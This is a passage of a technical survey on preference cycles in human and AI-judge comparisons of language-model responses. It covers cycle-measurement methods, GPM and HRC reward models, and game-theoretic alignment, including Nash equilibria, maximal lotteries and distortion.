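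Some preference cycles seem to be real. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna tested people on sets of options in which each option is more likely than not to beat the next, and the last is more likely than not to beat the first. They concluded that the resulting cycles reflected people's actual preferences. But they designed those options to encourage cycles, and people don't write chatbot answers that way. The psychological evidence gives little reason to expect many cycles when one person compares ordinary responses.

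### Consistent people who disagree

Pooling creates cycles much more easily. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a majority can be inconsistent when every voter is consistent. Three labelers are enough:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | A | B | C |
| Labeler 2 | B | C | A |
| Labeler 3 | C | A | B |

Labelers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, labelers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and labelers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A randomly chosen labeler therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability two thirds each. This matters for preference games because Munos and colleagues define the payoff by the preference of a randomly chosen human. Asking each labeler more often wouldn't remove the cycle, since none of them made a mistake.

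How often majority cycles should occur depends on how much people disagree. If three labelers each rank three responses completely at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. The chance grows with the number of responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* derives a lower bound on the probability of a cycle for three or more labelers, but the bound comes from a model of preferences, not from data. The random case probably overestimates how often cycles occur, because real labelers agree on some comparisons, such as preferring a correct answer to gibberish.

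Few studies have measured how often human comparisons of language-model outputs form cycles. One reason is that many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) introduces a large set of human preferences over long answers to questions, but the cycle rates it reports are for AI judges. The claim that human feedback is full of cycles therefore rests mostly on Condorcet's argument and on psychology experiments with gambles.

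### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

The evidence on AI judges is much better because they are easy to query. A judge that flips a coin provides a useful baseline. The three comparisons among three responses have eight possible sets of outcomes, two of which are cycles, so coin flips would produce cycles in 25% of triples.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. For each prompt, they had a judge compare answers from sets of three models. They showed the judge every pair twice in each order and averaged the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of prompts produced a cycle when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% did when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23%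 regardless of how much the models differed in quality.

GPT-3.5-Turbo produces cycles at close to the rate expected from coin flips, so they are hardly evidence of preferences. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three verdicts changed when Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the answers.

This position bias can create cycles or hide them. If a judge always picks the answer it reads first, and the trainer shows A before B, B before C and C before A, every triple forms a cycle. If the trainer always shows the answers in alphabetical order, there are no cycles and the judge looks perfectly consistent. If the order is random, 25% of triples form cycles on average. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reveals that this judge has no preference.

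Position bias doesn't explain all of the cycles, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some, though fewer, on prompts where all three of its verdicts stayed the same in both orders. Averaging over both orders, instead of choosing one at random, cut its cycles by 17% to 44%. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles, and so did allowing ties. These results suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs when the answers are close.

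Cycles nearly disappear when results are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no cycle in the overall win rates, which differed only slightly from what a single scale of model strength would predict. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have done the same, but it won 72%. A training game can still contain cycles on individual prompts, since a policy can answer each prompt differently.

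Other studies find similar rates. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cycles. They stress that 33% to 50% of documents had at least one cycle, and up to 67% when the judges compared fluency. A low cycle rate can produce shares this high because eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rate of 1.4% means about 0.8 cycles per document.

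Gupta and Kumar call the cycles sparse noise in one place but deny that they are random noise in another, because the cycles cluster in a few documents. The clustering doesn't rule out noise. Gupta and Kumar suggest that the summaries of these documents typically differ only slightly in quality, which is where a noisy judge would make most of its errors. In the document with the most cycles, 17 of Mistral-Small's 56 triples were cycles, compared with an average of 14 for coin flips. Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to break every cycle did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones.

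*LFQA-HP-1M* reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures may not be comparable with the others because the paper treats some triples as untestable, such as those in which one response has already won both of its comparisons. Leaving those triples out of the total raises the rate. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews several such studies and concludes that cycles are common, vary with the model and the task, and are worse for weaker judges.

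In a larger test, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used an automated judge called JEV to compare 80 responses in every possible pair. Only 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% of cases, but strong stochastic transitivity, which a Bradley-Terry model requires, held in only 80.2%. For this judge, a single ranking is nearly always possible, but the win rates often don't fit a Bradley-Terry model. The order of the two responses mattered only when JEV was unsure. Swapping them changed none of the 12,103 verdicts it gave with more than 95% probability, but 37% of those below 50%.

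#### Several rankings inside one judge

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that noise around a single ranking can't explain such inconsistencies. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of jokes, people in a moral dilemma, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model saw every pair in both orders with four wordings. They then tested whether any single set of scores plus random noise could produce the observed violations of strong stochastic transitivity. In nearly all cases none could, and the violations remained significant when they held the wording and order fixed.

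In one example, GPT-OSS 20B was asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that each model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one of them each time it answers. If so, a single judge's overall preferences could form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent, as in Condorcet's paradox.

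The results on factual questions make explanations based on conflicting values less convincing. The best fit for OLMo 3 7B used the equivalent of almost five rankings of cities by population, although there is only one correct ranking. The best fit for Gemma 4 31B used only one. A clash of values does not explain OLMo's inconsistent answers about population, and whatever does explain them could also affect its answers to the moral dilemmas. The test also assumes that the noise is equally large for every item, so a judge with a single ranking could fail it if some items are harder to assess than others.

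Judges that follow a rubric have a further source of cycles. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back to Blackwell*, cycles can come from inconsistent rankings on one criterion or from squeezing several criteria into a single measure. If accuracy, brevity and tone take the place of the three labelers in Condorcet's table, a judge that goes by the majority of criteria will produce a cycle without making any error. (Some game methods keep the criteria separate.)

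### How to measure cycles before training

A trainer can adapt these studies into a check on their own judge and prompts.

1. Sample three or four responses per prompt from the policy that is about to train. Responses from models of very different quality would be easier to tell apart and would probably show fewer cycles.
2. Ask the judge about every pair in both orders, several times. If the judge runs at temperature zero, which makes it nearly deterministic, vary the wording of the instructions, since plain repetition adds almost no information.
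3. Average the verdicts for each pair, pick the winner and count the cyclic triples. Count separately the triples whose three verdicts hold in both orders.
4. Fit one score per response to the same data, simulate the same number of verdicts from those scores, and count the cycles again. A thousand simulations show how many cycles noise alone would produce.
5. Question the judge again about the triples that looked cyclic, and use only the new verdicts. Cycles that came from random noise will mostly vanish.

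The fourth step matters because noise produces far more cycles than one might expect. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, A then beats C 69% of the time, so there is no true cycle. With a single verdict per pair, the chance of seeing one anyway is

$$0.6\times0.6\times0.31+0.4\times0.4\times0.69\approx0.22.$$

Now suppose instead that there is a true cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The chance of seeing a cycle is $0.6^3+0.4^3=0.28$, which is hardly any higher. The two cases separate only when the trainer takes the majority of many independent verdicts:

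| Verdicts per pair | Apparent cycles with no true cycle | Apparent cycles with a true cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 9 | 12% | 41% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 94% |

With nine verdicts per pair and 500 such triples from different prompts, noise alone would produce about 61 cycles, give or take 7. A count of 65 would therefore be consistent with noise, while a count of 100 would be good evidence that noise isn't the only cause.

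Data can depart from a Bradley-Terry simulation without containing cycles, because the win rates may not follow the logistic curve. Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating from the data how win rates rise with the gap between two scores. A simpler safeguard is to give most weight to the fifth step, since a cycle that persists in fresh verdicts doesn't depend on the choice of curve. Persistence shows that the judge repeats the cycle reliably, but not that people would agree with it, so the trainer should show a sample of the persistent triples to human labelers.

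### Judges that can represent a cycle

A Bradley-Terry reward model reduces each response to one number, so it loses any cycles in the preferences before self-play begins. If the check finds real cycles, the trainer needs a different kind of judge.

The simplest kind of judge that can represent cycles processes both responses together. PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin introduced in 2023, does this by taking the prompt and both responses as one sequence and predicting which response is better. Its predictions for different pairs need not be consistent with each other, so it can represent any cycle. Wu and colleagues used it as the judge for SPPO.

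Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe two drawbacks of pairwise models. The verdict depends on the order of the responses, even when the trainer shuffles the order in the training data. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of responses. Scoring five responses takes five passes through a Bradley-Terry model, but comparing every pair takes ten passes through a pairwise model, or twenty to cover both orders.

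#### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model (GPM) to represent cycles without these costs. It reads each response once, together with the prompt, and turns it into a vector $v$ with an even number of entries. The score for one response against another is

$$s(y_i \succ y_j)=\langle R\,v_i,\;v_j\rangle,\qquad R=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

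and the logistic function turns this score into a win probability. Longer vectors use one copy of $R$ for every two entries. The product is antisymmetric, which means that swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the score. The two win probabilities therefore always add up to one, and position bias between the responses is impossible by construction.

In two dimensions, with vectors of length one, the score is the sine of the angle from $v_i$ to $v_j$. Three responses placed at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle, because each is 120 degrees behind the next. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so each response beats the next about 70% of the time. If the vectors can have any length, setting $v_i = (r_i, 1)$ gives a score of $r_i-r_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With enough dimensions, the GPM can reproduce any table of pairwise scores.

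#### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

A two-dimensional GPM can't represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth response that beats them all. The fourth would need all three to lie within the half circle ahead of it, and responses in a half circle can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model to fix this. It adds an ordinary scalar reward to the GPM's score:

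$$s_{\text{HRC}}(y_i,y_j)=\underbrace{r_i-r_j}_{\text{scalar part}}+\underbrace{v_i^{\top}W v_j}_{\text{cyclic part}},$$

where $W$ is antisymmetric. A response with a high enough reward can beat everything else, whatever cycle the others form.

Huang and colleagues also claim that a GPM of any fixed size will fail for some cycle with a dominant response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that no dominant response fits one particular arrangement of the cycle's vectors. The same cycle can be arranged to leave room for one, as in the four-dimensional arrangement they construct earlier in the proof. The HRC model may still learn such patterns more easily, and in their synthetic tests it found the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional GPM.

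The split between the two parts is also imperfect. The second part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged about $(0.13,-0.51)$, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the second part may contain some of the ordinary ranking.

### Accuracy on synthetic cycles and on real data

Zhang and colleagues first tested the GPM on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rates responses for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They chose triples of responses and changed the criterion from one pair to the next so that the preferences formed a cycle. The GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly on all four resulting datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it must get at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong and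 cannot exceed 67%. Zhang and colleagues instead compare its accuracy with random guessing.

The advantage is much smaller on real data. RewardBench tests whether a judge prefers a known better answer to a known worse one, and RewardBench 2 tests whether it can pick the best of four. The table gives average accuracy in percent, using the best vector size for the GPM and the HRC model.

| Benchmark and study | Judge's base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
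|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

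The GPM's largest gain over Bradley-Terry, 7.4 points with Gemma-2B, shrank to 1.2 when Huang and colleagues retrained both models. Most of the change came from the Bradley-Terry baseline, which scored almost five points higher. The HRC model beats Bradley-Terry in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

Even these gains probably don't come from representing cycles. Picking the better of two answers, or the best of four, involves no cycles, so a judge with a perfect scalar score could get every such question right. The extra vector entries may just make the judge easier to train or more flexible. A fair test would need real sets of three answers for which human labelers reliably prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and neither paper includes such a test.

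#### Policies trained with these judges

Zhang and colleagues also ran three rounds of SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each judge and tested the resulting policies against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. With the Gemma-2B judges, the GPM's policy won 45.6% of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry policy won 42.1%. But the GPM's policy wrote longer answers, averaging 2,498 tokens compared with 2,136. After a statistical correction for the AlpacaEval judge's bias toward longer answers, the GPM's policy won 36.1% and the Bradley-Terry policy won 40.0%. The ranking also reversed after this correction with the 8-billion-parameter judges.

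Huang and colleagues found that the HRC judge raised the length-controlled win rate from 40.1% to 43.0% when the judges used Gemma-2B, but only from 40.56% to 40.62% when they used Llama-3.1-8B. The cyclic part of the judge added almost nothing with the better base model.

Huang and colleagues got higher scores with Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), a version of SPPO that changes the weights of the two parts from round to round. In round $t$ the judge's score is

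$$s_t=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{scalar}}+\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

They prove that the average of all the policies approaches the full game's equilibrium as the number of rounds grows, because the weights approach one. With their default of $\lambda=1$, the length-controlled win rate after three rounds was 44.8% with the Gemma-2B judge and 41.9% with the Llama judge.

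These runs gave the cyclic part little weight. At $\lambda=1$ its weight is zero in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the scalar part's weight starts at 2 and falls only to 1.58. In the first round, with the cyclic part switched off, DSPPO already scored higher than SPPO with the full HRC judge for both base models. Starting with the cyclic part instead gave worse results than constant weights, with $\lambda=-1$ reaching 38.7% against 40.6% after three rounds with the Llama judge. Huang and colleagues take this as support for teaching the simple ranking first. The results fit at least as well with the cyclic part being mostly noise, although doubling the scalar part also makes the judge's preferences sharper, which could help by itself.

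### Are the cycles worth optimizing?

Scalar rewards plausibly lose real information about preferences. A group can have cyclic preferences even when each person's are consistent, and a score fitted to their pooled choices then hides the disagreement. GPT-4-Turbo's remaining cycles aren't all due to position bias, and Chawla and colleagues found structure that ordinary noise around one ranking doesn't explain. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes filtering cycles out of an AI judge's verdicts, but notes that this may discard valid preferences if the cycles are genuine.

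Most of the measured cycles seem to come from judges making errors on close comparisons. Cycles are more common with weaker judges and with similar responses, and the weakest judge that Xu and colleagues tested did little better than chance. There is little human data that could show whether people's preferences form the same cycles. On current evidence, a trainer should assume that an AI judge's cycles are errors until human judgments show the same ones.

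Random errors by the judge can make individual verdicts cyclic, but they average out in the win rates that define the game, so they mainly increase the number of samples needed. Systematic errors remain in the win rates however many samples are taken. If a judge's preferences form a cycle because it reliably favors the more detailed answer in one pair and the more concise in another, that cycle becomes part of the payoff, and the equilibrium policy will mix its answers in response. A scalar reward model would at least reduce that cycle to a ranking, though it could still learn the judge's other biases.

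When the cycle count is close to what the simulation predicts, cycles are not a reason to choose a game, though a pairwise judge may still be useful in cases like the 60-60-90 example, where a fitted score picks the wrong winner. When many cycles persist but human labelers don't share them, the money is better spent on a stronger judge or a clearer rubric than on a judge that represents the errors more accurately. If the labelers do share them, a scalar reward can't represent their preferences, and the trainer needs a pairwise judge, a GPM or an HRC model before the game's guarantees can apply to those preferences.

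## Is the equilibrium the right target?

Choosing a Nash equilibrium of the preference game amounts to applying a voting rule that takes the win rate for every pair of responses and returns the probability with which a model should give each response. The rule's merits don't depend on the algorithm that finds the equilibrium.

### When the game and the reward agree

A Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory, is a response that wins more than half its comparisons with each of the others. If there is one, the equilibrium policy always gives it, because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses overall to one that always gives the Condorcet winner.

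Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner, so a policy that maximizes the score without a KL penalty ends up at that response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves these results assuming that no two responses tie exactly. It also proves that without a Condorcet winner, every equilibrium policy mixes at least three responses. So if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, a preference game leads to no better policy than ordinary RLHF.

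The game and the reward can disagree even without a cycle, as the earlier 60-60-90 case showed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. Three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always answers blue. A reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison instead favors the color with the most pairwise wins in total, which is red, with seven to blue's six and green's two. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would have three wins to red's two and the reward would favor blue.

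Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,048 simulated comparisons. The copy trained with a reward model almost always answered red, but switched to blue when they left out green. The copy trained with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, answered blue in both cases. The experiment used only one prompt and three one-word answers. It confirms that the algorithms reach their theoretical targets, but it can't show that users would like the results.

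The effect of green is one case of a more general problem. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the fitted scores depend on which responses the labelers compared. The fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the training responses, and that average changes with the mix of responses. A reward model trained on an old policy's outputs may therefore rank two answers differently from one trained on a newer policy's outputs, even if preferences haven't changed. A model of pairwise preferences avoids this in the ideal case, though with limited data it will still be more accurate on the kinds of text it has seen.

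### What a KL penalty or a limited network changes

In practice almost everyone trains with a KL penalty, and then the game and the reward have different solutions even under a perfect Bradley-Terry model. Munos and colleagues add a penalty of weight $\tau$ to the game for each player's divergence from the reference policy, and prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Since the equilibrium policy must be the best reply to itself, it has the same form as the RLHF solution, with a win rate in place of the score:

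$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\tau}\right).$$

Suppose there are only two responses, and the better one wins with probability $p$. RLHF adds $\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the log-odds of giving the better response, while the game adds $\frac1\tau\left(p-\frac12\right)$. If $p$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the RLHF term more than doubles, from $2.2/\beta$ to $4.6/\beta$. The game's term grows by less than a quarter, from $0.40/\tau$ to $0.49/\tau$, and can never exceed $0.5/\tau$. This limits how far a nearly unanimous preference can pull the policy from its reference, which helps if the judge is overconfident but hurts if the reference policy is bad and the judge is right.

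A network that can't represent every policy causes a similar split. Munos and colleagues construct an example with a weak, a middling and a strong response, whose Bradley-Terry scores are 0, $\log 2$ and $\log 9$. The strong response beats the weak one 90% of the time and the middling one 82% of the time, and the middling one beats the weak one 67% of the time. If the network could represent every policy, maximizing the reward and solving the game would both lead to the strong response. But suppose the network can give the strong response only if it gives the weak one twice as often.

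The highest average score then comes from giving the weak response two thirds of the time and the strong one a third of the time. That policy averages $\frac13\log 9\approx0.73$, compared with $\log 2\approx0.69$ for always giving the middling response. Yet the middling response wins the head-to-head:

$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{2}{11}=\tfrac{50}{99}\approx 0.505.$$

The reward gives full credit for an occasional excellent answer, while the score in the game depends only on how often an answer wins. The margin here is tiny, and the example doesn't show which objective is better. The game might suit someone who wants a reliably decent assistant, but the reward might be better for picking the best of many samples.

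### Three groups in a cycle

Munos and colleagues use another example to argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward does. Each of three groups cares about only one comparison and chooses at random in the others. A parameter $\epsilon$ makes the first group slightly smaller than the other two. With $\epsilon=0.06$ the groups are:

| Group | Share of people | What it always prefers |
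|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac13-\epsilon\approx0.273$ | $y_2$ to $y_1$ |
| 2 | $\frac13+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\approx0.363$ | $y_1$ to $y_3$ |
| 3 | $\frac13+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\approx0.363$ | $y_3$ to $y_2$ |

In each comparison, the people who don't care split evenly, so the winner's margin above one half is half the share of people who do care. $y_2$ beats $y_1$ by 0.137 (a win rate of 63.7%), while $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_3$ beats $y_2$ by 0.182 each. These preferences form a cycle.

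No response may win more than half the time against the equilibrium policy, and the policy ties with itself, so every response it gives with positive probability must win exactly half. Each response's margins, weighted by how often the opponent gives each answer, must therefore sum to zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
y_1:&\quad -0.137\,\pi_2+0.182\,\pi_3=0\\
y_2:&\quad \phantom{-}0.137\,\pi_1-0.182\,\pi_3=0\\
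y_3:&\quad -0.182\,\pi_1+0.182\,\pi_2=0
\end{aligned}$$

The last line gives $\pi_1=\pi_2$, and the first gives $\pi_3\approx0.752\,\pi_2$. Since the probabilities sum to one, the equilibrium is about $(0.363, 0.363, 0.273)$. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The Bradley-Terry reward depends only on each response's average win rate against the other two, which is 52.3% for $y_1$, 50% for $y_3$ and 47.8% for $y_2$. A policy that maximizes this reward always gives $y_1$, although $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 63.7% of the time. If group 1 were slightly larger than the others instead of slightly smaller, the policy would always give $y_2$. The equilibrium would barely change, which Munos and colleagues count as a further advantage.

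The contrast is this large only without a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty weight of 0.1, the RLHF solution is about $(0.54, 0.16, 0.30)$ and the equilibrium of the penalized game is about $(0.37, 0.32, 0.30)$. The penalty weights aren't strictly comparable, because scores and win rates have different scales, but in this example ordinary RLHF wouldn't put all its probability on one answer.

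The equilibrium also doesn't represent the groups in proportion to their size. Group 3 makes up 36.3% of the people, but its favorite, $y_3$, gets only 27.3% of the answers. Group 1 is the smallest, but its favorite, $y_2$, gets 36.3%. The equilibrium is the mixture that no other policy can beat, and it matches the group sizes only when the groups are equal.

### The equilibrium as a lottery

Voting theorists call the equilibrium policy a maximal lottery. Kreweras proposed the rule in 1965, and Fishburn studied it in 1984. A lottery is a probability distribution over options, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it in expected majority margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the preference game without a KL penalty has the same solution if an indifferent person counts as half a vote for each option. Real comparison data meet this condition if indifferent labelers choose at random,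 which is one more reason to shuffle the order of responses.

The connection matters because maximal lotteries have strong theoretical properties. Adding near-copies (clones) of one option doesn't change the chances of the others, which is valuable for language models because they can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite Brandl and Brandt's theorem that, among rules that may randomize, only maximal lotteries satisfy a probabilistic version of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem.

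#### How often the lottery would be a real mixture

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* predicts that mixtures are the normal case. If $m$ labelers each rank $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $n^{1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$. With three labelers, this is $1/\sqrt n$, so having 100 times as many responses makes a winner ten times less likely. The result also holds under a Luce model, where some rankings can be more likely than others. In this model, each labeler picks a favorite with probability proportional to the responses' weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on.

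The prediction depends partly on the model's weights staying within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows, which prevents any response from being overwhelmingly better than another. Most strings a language model could write are gibberish, so that bound would have to be enormous.

The more serious problem is that the theorem also requires the number of labelers to stay fixed. In a Luce model, a random person prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of response $i$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log\lambda_i$ as the score, so the preferences of the whole population have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a few labelers judge a vast number of responses. If the payoff instead reflects a randomly chosen human, the same model has a Condorcet winner unless the top weights are tied. The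 theorem is therefore a good warning about small panels of labelers, but weak evidence that an equilibrium policy will give varied answers.

#### What accuracy the judge needs

Even without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium excludes many responses. Under the no-ties assumption, the equilibrium policy assigns no probability to responses outside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. It may also exclude some responses in the set. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example in which four responses form a cycle and the only equilibrium assigns probability one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

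Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* how much of this still holds if the payoff is a function $\Psi$ of the win rate instead of the win rate itself. To guarantee that a Condorcet winner is always chosen, the payoff must be below $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for losing a comparison and at least $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for winning one. To guarantee that the policy stays in the Smith set, a continuous payoff must also be symmetric, with $\Psi(t)+\Psi(1-t)=2\Psi(\tfrac12)$.

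These conditions are lenient. A judge can misstate every win rate and still lead to the Condorcet winner, as long as it picks the right winner of each pair and scores a response as tied with itself. Noise is most harmful when the true win rate is near 50%, because it can make the judge pick the wrong winner. The log-odds $\log\frac{t}{1-t}$ also meets both conditions, and under the Bradley-Terry model it turns the game back into RLHF.

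The conditions don't determine the proportions of the mixture. In the three-group example, a log-odds payoff changes the equilibrium slightly, to $(0.365, 0.365, 0.269)$, and a payoff of one point per win, regardless of margin, gives a third to each response. A trainer who cares about the exact proportions needs an accurate judge and a reason to prefer one payoff over another.

### Majorities and the strength of preferences

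If 51% of people prefer A to B, the equilibrium policy always answers A, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. Claims that the game preserves minority views apply only when there is no Condorcet winner. Reward maximization has the same flaw, so this isn't a reason to return to RLHF.

One remedy would be to make the policy's answers follow the spread of opinion, so that B appears 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this goal preference matching. They prove that no smooth payoff a model could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the target distribution, even if the Bradley-Terry model holds. A KL penalty keeps some variety, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that this variety comes from the pretrained model, which reflects how likely a text is rather than how many people want it.

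Matching isn't always desirable, though. If 10% of people believe a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, the model shouldn't give that answer 10% of the time. Matching is most justified for questions of taste or values, but a single game over all prompts treats questions of fact the same way.

Another objection is that votes don't measure how much people care. In the color example, nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last. If each step in rank matters equally to everyone, red gives the group more total satisfaction, and the equilibrium, blue, is the wrong choice. But if the three people who rank blue first would get little satisfaction from any other color, blue is the right choice.

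Pairwise data contain some information about how strong preferences are, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer A and pick it 55% of the time, while 49% strongly prefer B and pick it 95% of the time. A then wins only $0.51\times0.55+0.49\times0.05\approx 31\%$ of comparisons, and the equilibrium policy always chooses B. If everyone always picked their favorite, A would win 51% of comparisons and the data would not reflect the difference in strength.

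*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) quantifies the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. The equilibrium's distortion is about $\beta/2$, where $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL weight) describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. At $\beta=10$, the equilibrium policy could deliver as little as a fifth of the achievable average utility. The guarantee gets worse as $\beta$ grows because the more consistently people choose, the less their choices reveal about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

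No method that learns from the same comparisons can guarantee lower distortion than the equilibrium. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment*, RLHF does worse even without a KL constraint and exponentially worse with one. Its distortion has no upper limit if the compared pairs are not independent draws from one distribution. These are worst cases, and the paper leaves open how bad RLHF is when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as is common in practice. Still, someone who worries about strength of preference should collect richer data, such as ratings of how much better one answer is, before expecting a change of objective to help.

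### One answer or several

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium requires the model to randomize, which users may not want. Someone who asks the same question twice could get two incompatible recommendations, and nothing in either answer would indicate that the other exists. Maura-Rivero and colleagues defend randomizing, arguing that an even split reflects the lack of consensus. In their experiment with a three-way cycle, the SPO policy gave each color about a third of the time, while the reward-trained policy settled on green by chance.

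The fairness argument for randomizing has merit when preferences form a cycle, because a majority would prefer another answer to whichever one the model settles on. But the argument requires the cycle to come from real disagreement among people. If it comes from a judge's errors, as most of the measured cycles seem to, randomizing doesn't make the outcome fairer to anyone. A single response that sets out the alternatives is also often better than a lottery. If most people prefer that response to each one-sided answer, it is the Condorcet winner and there is no need to randomize. This works only if the model sometimes writes such a response during training and the judge prefers it to the one-sided answers.

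Deployment can undo the mixture anyway, because many applications lower the sampling temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely text. In the three-group example, that would shift the policy away from $y_3$ and toward the other two responses, and another policy could then beat it.

The opposite complaint, that the equilibrium policy varies too little, has become stronger as more systems generate several answers and keep the best one. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a system that draws $k$ responses and lets the user choose among them, and ask what share of comparisons the system can guarantee to win against any rival that gives a single response. For $k=1$ the share is one half, which the ordinary equilibrium achieves.

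Cai and Zheng prove that for some populations, the ordinary equilibrium's guaranteed win rate stays arbitrarily close to one half, however large $k$, the number of samples the user sees, becomes. In the 51-to-49 case, for example, ten samples from the equilibrium policy are all A, so a rival that answers B still satisfies the other 49% of people better. A policy that answered A and B equally often would show both within five samples 94% of the time.

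The best possible guarantee is $k/(k+1)$, or 80% with four samples. Cai and Zheng prove that a single policy sampled $k$ times can reach it, if training uses a different game with $k+1$ players. These theorems concern ideal policies and assume that the user, or a model standing in for the user, reliably picks the best sample. As related evidence, Cai and Zheng cite a 2025 finding by Yue and others that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks can leave a model less likely than its base version to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

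The extra variety lowers the guaranteed win rate when users see only one answer. A policy with the 80% guarantee for four samples is guaranteed to win only 20% of comparisons when it draws only one, compared with 50% for the ordinary equilibrium. A trainer therefore needs to know how many answers the deployed system will draw before choosing an equilibrium to aim for.

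## Choosing the opponent and the regularization

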